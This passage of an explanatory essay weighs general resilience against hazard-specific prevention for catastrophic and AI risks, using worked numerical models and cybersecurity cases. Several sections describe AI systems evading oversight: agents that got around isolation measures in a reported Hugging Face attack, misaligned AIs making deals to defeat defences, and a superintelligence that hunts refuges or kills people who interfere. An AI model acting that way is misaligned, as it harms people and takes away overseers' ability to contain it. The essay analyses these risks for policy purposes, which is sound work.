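Here Q(t) is the quality of the service at time t, as a percentage of normal. If a shock cuts a hospital to 40% of its capacity and it recovers steadily over ten days, the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point days. If spare equipment keeps capacity at 70% and the hospital recovers steadily over five days, the loss is ½ × 30 × 5 = 75, a quarter as much. The formula works the same way whether a cyberattack, a flood or a faulty AI agent caused the failure. But the loss also depends on how severe the shock was, so a single mild emergency can make a fragile hospital look resilient.

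General resilience can be tested without waiting for a disaster. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random, which forces its engineers to build a service that survives unexpected failures. A government could similarly drill hospitals, banks and power companies on an emergency that it had kept secret and that their plans did not cover, then publish how long each took to restore its service. Such drills would still be limited to emergencies their organisers could imagine, and nobody can safely switch off a national power grid as a test. But they would distinguish organisations that can improvise from those that can only follow a plan, which the Global Health Security Index did not do for the United States.

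## Hazards from which there is no recovery

A hospital can restore its service after a cyberattack because its staff are still alive and other hospitals can take its patients in the meantime. Resilience requires survivors with time to adapt. *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* (Baum, 2018) treats a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of civilisation as a whole and may push humanity into a fundamentally different state. After a regional disaster, other regions can send help, but a global one might leave no region able to do so.

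Resilience can still do a lot if some people survive. Estimates of the smallest isolated population likely to last for many generations run from 150 to 40,000 people, so a well-stocked refuge might save the species even if its builders did not know which disaster to expect. The same food reserves would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption, any of which could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Existing stocks would feed everyone for an estimated four to seven months. People could also eat crops that now go to livestock, which in normal conditions would yield enough calories for four billion people. Baum is less confident that survivors would eventually rebuild civilisation. Many writers assume they would, but he reports that a study he led found no empirical support for this.

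An asteroid doesn't look for refuges, but a hostile AI might.

### Plague in Venice

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argues that people nearly always know something about a threat, and that this knowledge helps them analyse both its risk and their resilience to it. Even a household that stores food and water for an unspecified emergency is assuming that the emergency might interrupt its supplies. If people knew nothing at all about a threat, they could analyse neither its risk nor their resilience. Baum therefore disagrees with some advocates of resilience, who argue that becoming more resilient is the sensible response to an unknown threat because nobody can calculate its risk.

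Baum's example is Venice during the plague. The Black Death reached the city in 1348, more than five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it. But the Venetians could see that something was spreading the disease and that it was killing many people, and they eventually quarantined incoming ships. Baum counts this as both risk management and resilience, because quarantine made an outbreak less likely and let the port keep trading while there was plague elsewhere.

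Venice's officials also had time to learn from each outbreak of plague, because no outbreak killed everyone. The city opened its first permanent plague hospital in 1423, 75 years after the Black Death arrived. Plague still killed about a third of the population in 1630–31, and the city recovered from that too.

Baum contrasts this with two threats that might be vastly more powerful than humanity: a superintelligent AI and hostile extraterrestrials. He thinks people could do little to become more resilient to either, so lowering the probability of the threat would probably achieve more. They can also begin to estimate that probability, at least roughly. For example, AI is the more likely of the two because people are trying to build it. Baum's conclusion about resilience applies only to an AI vastly more powerful than its opponents. Most of the AI harms seen so far, such as fraud and misbehaving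 agents, are more like the plague in Venice, because people survive them and can adapt.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known argument that no defence would work against a superintelligence. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they expect it to defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. They argue in the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, that this can be known in advance, just as it is easy to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win even though its moves are hard to predict.

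The moves of a chess game determine its result, but an amateur predicting how Stockfish will do in a game does better to ignore the individual moves and rely on the general fact that Stockfish chooses moves better than its opponent does. Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play those moves and would be as strong as Stockfish. An amateur's best guesses are only amateur moves, and a game built from them might well end in a loss for Stockfish.

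Chess ratings can roughly quantify the prediction. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's rating is about 2,850, and one estimate for Stockfish 14 is about 3,550. The 700-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.7%, or less than two points in a hundred games. This is approximate because ratings for programs and people come mostly from separate pools of games, but it still allows a confident forecast of the winner without any information about the moves.

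The comparison assumes premise 1 in its most extreme form but counts against general resilience. Unlike an earthquake, an intelligent opponent can study our preparations and choose a method they don't cover. In the earlier example of the forest, evenly spaced firebreaks are a good precaution against an arsonist who lights one fire, because they leave no weak half to aim at, but they are useless against one who can light all eleven blocks at once. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be in the second situation, so the only good option is to avoid facing such an opponent.

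A conflict between people and AI might not resemble chess, where both sides start with equal pieces. People would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal recalls playing as a child against a much stronger father. When the father began without his queen, titotal had a chance of winning, though he still lost often. Enough extra resources can therefore make up for less skill. But a chess player can't persuade an opponent to hand over a rook, whereas companies and governments are already giving AI systems access to software, money and military intelligence. The AI's handicap might be much smaller by the time a conflict began.

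Nobody knows how large a handicap would offset a given advantage in intelligence, or whether the advantage would become that large. *Resources for Chapter 6*, another page of the supplement, calls the attempt to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair", which is a weaker claim than certain defeat. Kraus (2025) treats the outcome of such a conflict as open to argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare. The chess comparison explains well how someone could be confident about the result without knowing the method, but it doesn't establish that anyone should be confident in this case.

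### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison at an earlier step, because they think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They would measure power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people did 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. An AI system's power likewise depends on what surrounds it, including which accounts it can open, which machines it can run and who is watching it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires.

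They also doubt that much of life resembles chess. Some outcomes depend so heavily on chance that greater intelligence hardly helps, as with predicting a fair coin toss. They think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading others to act against their own interests, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either. Experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but those experiments concerned policy opinions and donations of a few pence, and persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station would be much harder.

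In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario) agrees that performance has limits but sees no reason to place them at the level of today's best people. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits to be the best possible forecasters. Since then, researchers have found "superforecasters" who do better, and ways of combining forecasts that do better still.

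The group accepts that monitoring and restricted access would work for AI systems near human level and expects them to provide useful time, but it thinks they would fail against a much more capable system. Borrowing from the computer scientist James Mickens, it compares these measures to ordinary computer security, which protects people from common criminals but not from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies facing opponents like that also make sure that their own agents are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

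Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI too. The AI Futures Project answers that there is no defence if the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are both misaligned, since the two might make a deal. In a footnote, it allows that defence might be possible if only some of the AIs are misaligned. That is a large exception, but it would apply less often if developers used similar training methods, since their systems might then all be misaligned.

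The July attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the agents stopped mostly because of an external limit, the end of their runs. But they had got around the measures meant to isolate them, and they were far less capable than the systems that worry the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money quickly would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Diversity prevents one failure from bringing down everything, but it can slow a coordinated response. When a hazard allows only one attempt at a response, speed might matter more than that protection.

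### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare these strategies. They divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Their "resilience" is narrower than general resilience, which includes much of their response layer as well. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

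p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once both the others have.

Suppose that over a century c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. Then p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves p. But taking two percentage points off g cuts the risk by a tenth, while taking two off e cuts it by two-fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which layer's failure rate is cheapest to halve. Each further halving of the same rate usually costs more, so a large enough budget should be spread across all three layers. One exception is a large asteroid impact, which does global damage almost at once. In that case g is close to 100%, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

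The calculation changes if one cause can defeat every layer. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that somebody builds a hostile superintelligence against which response and resilience always fail. If nobody does, the original risk of 1 in 1,000 remains. The total risk is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high as before.

| Change | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10% |
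| Halve e for the ordinary risk | 1.05% |
| Halve the chance of the superintelligence | 0.60% |

Better resilience would now remove less than a twentieth of the total risk, while making the superintelligence less likely would remove nearly half. These invented numbers illustrate Baum's conclusion. But someone who put the chance of an unstoppable superintelligence at 1 in 100,000 would find resilience almost as valuable as before.

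In this example, a planner who treated the three layers as independent would badly underestimate the danger. Averaged over both possibilities, prevention fails 10.9% of the time, response would fail 20.8% of the time and resilience 5.95%. Multiplying these rates gives about 1 in 740, an eighth of the true figure of 1 in 91. The formula avoids this mistake if g and e describe what happens after the earlier layers have failed. But humanity survived every past disaster, so those disasters are a poor guide to how well the last layer would hold against a hazard that had already got past the first two.

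Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate their scheme with nearly this case, in which an AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They call the danger in the last stage an "agency risk", meaning that someone or something is deliberately trying to reach everybody. Such an opponent can anticipate the survivors' plans, so a shelter that would protect them from a pandemic might only reveal their location.

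More ordinary causes can also weaken several layers. In 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria diverted flights to neighbouring Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the usual route to the runway there, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. Two jumbo jets collided on it, killing 583 people. The bomb had indirectly removed a safeguard at a different airport. A regional war might do the same on a larger scale by ending the cooperation that governments need to contain a pandemic.

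The layers can also interfere with each other. Critics of civil defence in the 1960s worried that governments with good shelters would try to fight and win a nuclear war instead of preventing one. Baum thinks this effect is probably limited for global catastrophes, because few people would accept something so horrible just because some would survive. He adds that nobody has studied this rigorously.

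Prevention doesn't have to follow a list of threats. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that institutions doing risky work adopt general safety norms and regularly scan for unknown dangers. Confining and monitoring AI systems doesn't depend on a list of methods either. Someone can therefore accept that hazards are open-ended and still put most of the money into prevention.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

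The argument for prevention is much weaker when a catastrophe takes decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the superintelligence scenario "decisive" because one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects. It also describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation, lost privacy, unfair automated decisions and economic disruption, interact over a long period and wear down society's resilience. In this scenario, an outside shock that a healthier society would have survived eventually causes a collapse with no recovery.

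A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A society starts with a capacity to cope of 100. Each year AI-related harms remove 4 points, and the society repairs 10% of whatever it was missing at the start of the year. It collapses if its capacity falls below 20. After ten years the capacity is about 74, so a war or pandemic that removes 50 points leaves 24, and the society survives. After twenty years the capacity is about 65, so the same shock leaves 15 and the society collapses, even though the AI-related harm was the same every year.

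Without a shock, the capacity levels off at 60, where the annual repairs of 4 points match the annual harm. Repairing 20% of the damage each year instead of 10% would raise that level to 80, and the society could then absorb the shock at any time. Resilience is the main defence here because losing it makes the shock fatal. But halving the annual harm to 2 points would also raise the level to 80. Most of the harms that Kasirzadeh lists have already been identified, so privacy laws and rules against biased decisions could prevent some of that harm.

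Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may be irreversible, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. The climate comparison is better because, although adding warheads makes a nuclear war more dangerous, the war itself would still be abrupt and decisive. Her hypothesis also depends on a threshold beyond which society can't recover, and she leaves it to other work to find where that threshold lies. Societies often repair themselves faster after a scandal or a crisis, so the damage might never reach it. But the harms might also erode the ability to repair, for example by destroying the trust that people need to act together, in which case the model is too optimistic.

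Slow events give people more opportunity to adapt, as Baum notes, but people don't always take it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people may be bad at dealing with problems whose effects won't appear for generations, and that an unrecognised danger can spread further. In the model, a society that has settled at 60 seems stable because nothing gets worse from one year to the next. Its government could learn how much capacity it had lost only by running regular unannounced drills and comparing the results over decades.

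## Whether AI defends as broadly as it endangers

An AI model that helps a criminal find a weakness in a bank's software can help the bank find it too. So if general-purpose AI keeps producing new kinds of hazard, it may keep producing new kinds of defence as well. If this symmetry claim is true, premise 3 is doubtful, because safeguards could appear as fast as hazards, and AI would itself be a form of general resilience.

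In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account. This defensive use was well outside the project's main purpose, but the evidence is one anecdote from the company that makes the model.

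The symmetry claim can fail in at least four ways:

- A defender has to cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one.
- Destroying something can cost far less than protecting or repairing it.
- Slow institutions have to install most defences, while an attacker can act alone.
- Attackers may get a new ability as early as defenders do.

Each of these affects the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have used the term for several things, including what each side spends, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is of little use, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but judging whether AI defends as broadly as it endangers requires some idea of which side gains.

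### When both sides invest more

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a small army can't guard all of a long border, so a small invading force can find a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the invader has to fight its way through.

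They made a similar argument about software. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them. The table shows how many flaws remain open to the attacker.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Open flaws if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
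| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this model, if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools on both sides make matters worse until each side finds half the flaws, and then make them better. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, better tools only make matters worse. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to modernise, makes the same point, that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence.

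Even in the best row, an attacker who needs only one flaw has about a 63% chance of having one. Defenders usually deal with this by adding layers, so that one flaw is not enough. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layered defences as a race between detecting an intruder and the intruder getting past the next layer. If each of ten layers stops half the attacks that reach it, about 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. If attackers speed up until each layer stops only a third, about 17 in 1,000 get through, and the defender needs about 17 layers in total to get back to 1 in 1,000. Defenders have some control over attackers' speed, because they can require human approval for risky actions or limit how fast data leaves a network.

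Some technologies may never reach the stage at which defence gains. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should choose which technologies to speed up, and favour those that make defence easier. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive". His examples include air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge online claims. He doesn't expect profit alone to produce enough of these technologies.

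Buterin's second reason is political. Where defence is easy, people can live safely without a powerful central authority, and his example is mountainous Switzerland. Easy attack pushes governments towards surveillance and control. This argument overlaps with Barak's worry about concentrated power, and it gives anyone who wants to avoid both catastrophe and central control a reason to fund defence.

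Defensive technologies can be hard to tell apart from offensive ones. An air filter is plainly defensive, but a program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive abilities, sometimes unpredictably. Buterin's approach therefore works best for measures that contain little or no AI. He accepts that it may not be enough alone. In a second essay in January 2025, he suggested legal liability and, if that failed, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare.

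### Adaptation buffers and the four-month lag

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of CSET argues that governments can track the few companies at the frontier but can't keep a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long. The best model at any moment is extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching its abilities falls quickly afterwards. Restricting a given ability would therefore require steadily more invasive controls, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until every large garden came under suspicion.

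Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when bad actors can do it. A government can lengthen the buffer at either end, by modestly delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting the ability earlier. She would use the time for measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these would work without any AI, so her strategy doesn't depend on good AI beating bad AI.

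The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated this for the research group Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leader. Emberson's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

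The true lag may be longer. Edwards and Emberson could not count models that companies had built but not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6–7 months in October 2026, close to AISI's estimate of 4–7 months.

A browser company can repair its product in four to eight months, but a hospital needs far longer to replace old equipment, as does a legislature to pass a law. The lag also measures the buffer imperfectly, because a company's forecasts can start the buffer before a model's release and criminals can end it early by using closed models. Big Technology mentions a 26-year-old who allegedly hacked several South Korean banks this year with an open-source tool and Claude Code, a commercial product.

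Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape control, because people have no experience with that problem.

### Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them

AI has had its best chance to prove itself as a defender in software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them, more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems repaired most of the flaws they found,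 but nobody outside the contest had to agree to install the repairs.

Project Glasswing is a harder test, because the flaws are in software that people use. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and added about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

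Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

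Those numbers make the project look worse than it is. The record leaves out most of what the partners repaired in their own code. It also seems to miss some open-source repairs. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity noted that another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes in September, when the record had 202. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells information about software flaws. But even twice as many fixes would still be only about 1% of the findings.

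Much of the delay comes from checking. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic then offered maintainers a tool to do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had rejected 19 of 34 reports by early November and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. Anthropic says that over 90% of the findings it has checked are real. Curl is unusually well examined, which may explain some of the difference, but a volunteer maintainer has to read the bad reports too. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

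Companies repair flaws much faster when the code is their own. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. AI helps defenders most when whoever finds a flaw can also repair it. When someone else has to make the repair, the situation is closer to the one in the right-hand column of the table, except that defenders fix far fewer than half of the flaws.

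### Is this like fuzzing?

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think fuzzers, which search for software bugs automatically, set a precedent by helping defenders more than attackers. They add that organisations with an interest in defence paid for most of the work on fuzzers. Since language models build on those tools, they ask why a further improvement should need extraordinary government action.

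One reason for doubt is that the new models mostly find flaws that fuzzing misses. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used AI to find 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months. Only 8% were the kind that fuzzing catches, according to Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat*. Most of the rest were faults in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user open a file. The company was launching a product at the time, but if its figures are even roughly right, decades of fuzzing have left most of these flaws untouched, and defenders are starting with a large backlog.

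That doesn't refute the analogy, which depends on defenders having the same tools as attackers, better access to their own systems and money for repairs, not on the type of flaw. Companies with private code have all of these. Open-source projects publish their code, so an attacker can study it as easily as a maintainer can, and many projects have little money. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and want AI-assisted testing for them as well as for technology companies.

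### October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, announced that they would fix two critical flaws later that day. At least two security teams had independently used AI to find the problem. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never made one work. Details leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due, and several European governments took websites offline (Hindustan Times, *Is the internet still safe?*). The first fix did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers worked on updates for those.

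Serious flaws in other common software came to light in the same weeks, and Microsoft released its largest update so far, covering more than 1,400 flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Security staff began to call the month "Black October". UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*, citing The Guardian, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he no longer thought people could fix every bug.

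A security patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the weakness was. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is the most worrying result for the claim that AI defends as broadly as it endangers, because defenders can find a flaw first, fix it promptly and still give attackers the means to exploit it against everyone who has not updated.

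Still, attackers have so far used very few of the new flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) relays Google's figures:

| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | About 11 | About 18 |

Public disclosures of flaws doubled between January and August, to 10,740 a month, and attackers have exploited about one in 431 of those disclosed this year. In one case they began exploiting an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its disclosure. VulnCheck, which counts differently and gets higher rates, found that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of the year, about the same proportion as for other flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). The median time before exploitation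 fell from 120 days to 80.

All of this predates October. The seven professionals interviewed for the Reuters article *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* agreed that defenders had less time than before but disagreed about whether attackers would cause widespread damage. Stenberg thought AI mostly found exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expected "a couple years" of weekly alarms followed by safer software. His forecast follows the same pattern as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It assumes that people make the repairs and that new code adds flaws more slowly than old code loses them. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed this year in AI-related software alone.

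Testing cannot find every flaw in software, but mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of them. Sundararajan describes how Anthropic's researchers applied formal verification, which proves that a program meets stated requirements, to over 100 open-source libraries. A proof covers every possible input, so it removes the attacker's advantage of needing only one weakness. But it protects only against flaws that violate the requirements people thought to state.

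### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model comes to favour the defender because a program has a limited number of flaws and its owner can remove them. Nobody can remove the human body's weaknesses in the same way. Software companies can also copy a repair to a billion machines almost for free, whereas a vaccine has to pass trials and then be manufactured and injected.

An AI that instantly designed a COVID-19 vaccine would have saved only a few days of the eleven months between the publication of the virus's genome and the start of mass vaccination. AI would have to shorten trials and manufacturing to make a real difference, because an epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month.

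*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that a very good model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

Attackers face slow physical steps too, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, and the trial with laboratory novices found that AI did little to remove them. But an attacker can cause great harm with one success, while the defender has to protect a whole population. The best biological defences are therefore mostly those that work without AI first identifying a threat, such as clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment. These fit Buterin's and Toner's proposals well, but they support general preparation more than the claim that AI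 defends as broadly as it endangers.

### Using AI to find hazards early

To defend against hazards that nobody has identified, AI would have to detect trouble without knowing what to look for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes defensive systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, somewhat as an immune system does. In principle, these systems would catch new kinds of fraud as easily as known ones.

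False alarms are the main obstacle. A bank might handle 10 million payments a day, 100 of which involve a new kind of fraud. A detector that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000 would give staff 90 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and staff could check every alert in a morning. Whether such systems work depends on their error rate and on who reads the alerts, much as Glasswing depends on who checks the reports.

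Slow harms are harder to catch this way. A detector that learns from recent conversations with a chatbot would treat gradually increasing flattery as normal. Somebody also has to choose which systems to watch, and the resulting list is a kind of threat list. But a list of places such as banks, hospitals and sewage works is shorter than a list of attacks and goes out of date more slowly.

AI can also search for hazards before anyone exploits them. The PHP flaw is encouraging because AI showed that a weakness suspected for 22 years was dangerous, and people acted on it within hours. Many harms from earlier technologies went unheeded for lack of that kind of proof. But software is unusual in offering a quick and easy test of whether an attack works. If AI were used to predict that a new product would make its users delusional, or that a thousand firms' agents would all sell the same shares on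 the same morning, nobody could confirm it by running a program. A minister might receive hundreds of such warnings a week and have no better way to rank them than before. The automated researchers that repaired known alignment faults had the same limitation, since they needed a test to work towards.

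## Dividing effort between named hazards and general resilience

A minister who cannot rank hundreds of warnings still has to spend a budget. The dispute between threat lists and general resilience then becomes a question of whether the next $100 million, or any other fixed amount of effort, would do more good against one named hazard or in measures that help a little against everything.

Let w be the share of total risk that a hazard holds. A unit of specific effort removes a fraction t of one hazard, so it removes t × w of the total. A unit of general effort removes a smaller fraction g of every hazard, listed or not, so it removes g of the total. The next unit should go to general resilience if

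g > t × w

where w is the largest share still held by any hazard that people know how to safeguard against.

Suppose specific effort halves the risk from one hazard (t = 0.5) and general effort cuts the risk from every hazard by 5% (g = 0.05). The numbers here and in the examples below are invented. In this example, general effort reduces total risk more when every treatable hazard accounts for less than 10% of it. If all hazards are equal, this happens when there are more than ten.

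A large budget changes this slightly. With twelve equal hazards, the first specific unit removes only 4.2% of the risk, while the first general unit removes 5%. But one specific unit for each hazard would leave 50% of the total risk, while twelve general units would leave 54% (0.95¹²). If the budget covers one specific unit for every hazard, general effort is better only when there are at least fourteen hazards.

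### Unequal hazards

Suppose instead that four hazards carry 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of risk, and that each unit of effort spent on a hazard halves its risk. If specific safeguards work against all four, a unit of effort on the largest hazard always removes more risk than a unit of general effort. The largest hazard always accounts for at least a quarter of the remaining risk, so halving it removes at least 12.5% of what remains, compared with 5% for a general unit. After five specific units, for example, no hazard exceeds 10 and 37.5 units of risk remain. Another specific unit would then remove 5 units of risk, compared with 1.9 for a general unit.

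The answer changes if the smallest share belongs to unlisted hazards, which specific effort cannot reach.

| Specific units spent | Three listed hazards | Unlisted | Total | Next specific unit removes | Next general unit removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 30, 20 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 10, 7.5, 10 | 10 | 37.5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.5, 3.8, 2.5 | 10 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 14 | 1.3, 0.9, 1.3 | 10 | 13.4 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

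The first fourteen units of effort should go to safeguards against specific hazards, and every later unit should go to general resilience. If the unlisted hazards had a share of 40 and the listed ones had shares of 30, 20 and 10, only the first six units would go to specific safeguards. The number is also six with the original shares if each safeguard can halve its hazard only twice before it stops working, which is probably closer to how most safeguards behave.

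Even a planner who thinks unlisted hazards account for two-fifths of the risk should start with the worst named hazards, at least for these values of t and g.

### Uncertain shares, falling returns and shared measures

Planners rarely know what share of the risk each hazard holds. In this simple model they need only an average estimate of each share, because the risk that a unit of effort removes is proportional to the share, w. A hazard that is equally likely to hold 10% or 50% of the risk deserves the same effort as one that certainly holds 30%.

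But uncertainty about which hazards are worst brings their expected shares of the risk closer together, which favours general effort. Suppose one of twenty hazards holds 62% of the risk and the others hold 2% each, but nobody knows which is the largest. Each then has an expected share of 5%, so a unit of specific effort removes 2.5% of the total risk on average, while a unit of general effort removes 5%. Anyone who could identify the largest hazard would remove 31% with a single unit. With two units available, it would be better to use the first to look for that hazard, as long as the search had more than about an 18% chance of success. Advocates of focus and of resilience could therefore both support research into which hazards are worst.

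General effort probably has falling returns too. A hospital's first backup generator adds far more protection than its fifth. In the table, the fifteenth unit of effort removes only slightly more risk if it goes to general resilience than if it goes to a listed hazard. If a second general unit removed only 4% of the remaining risk instead of 5%, the sixteenth unit should go to a listed hazard, where it would remove about 4.7%. Planners would then alternate between the two kinds of effort.

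The model also assumes that g is the same for every hazard. If 40 of the 100 units of risk came from a hostile superintelligence that no preparation could withstand, a unit of general effort would remove 3 units of risk instead of 5.

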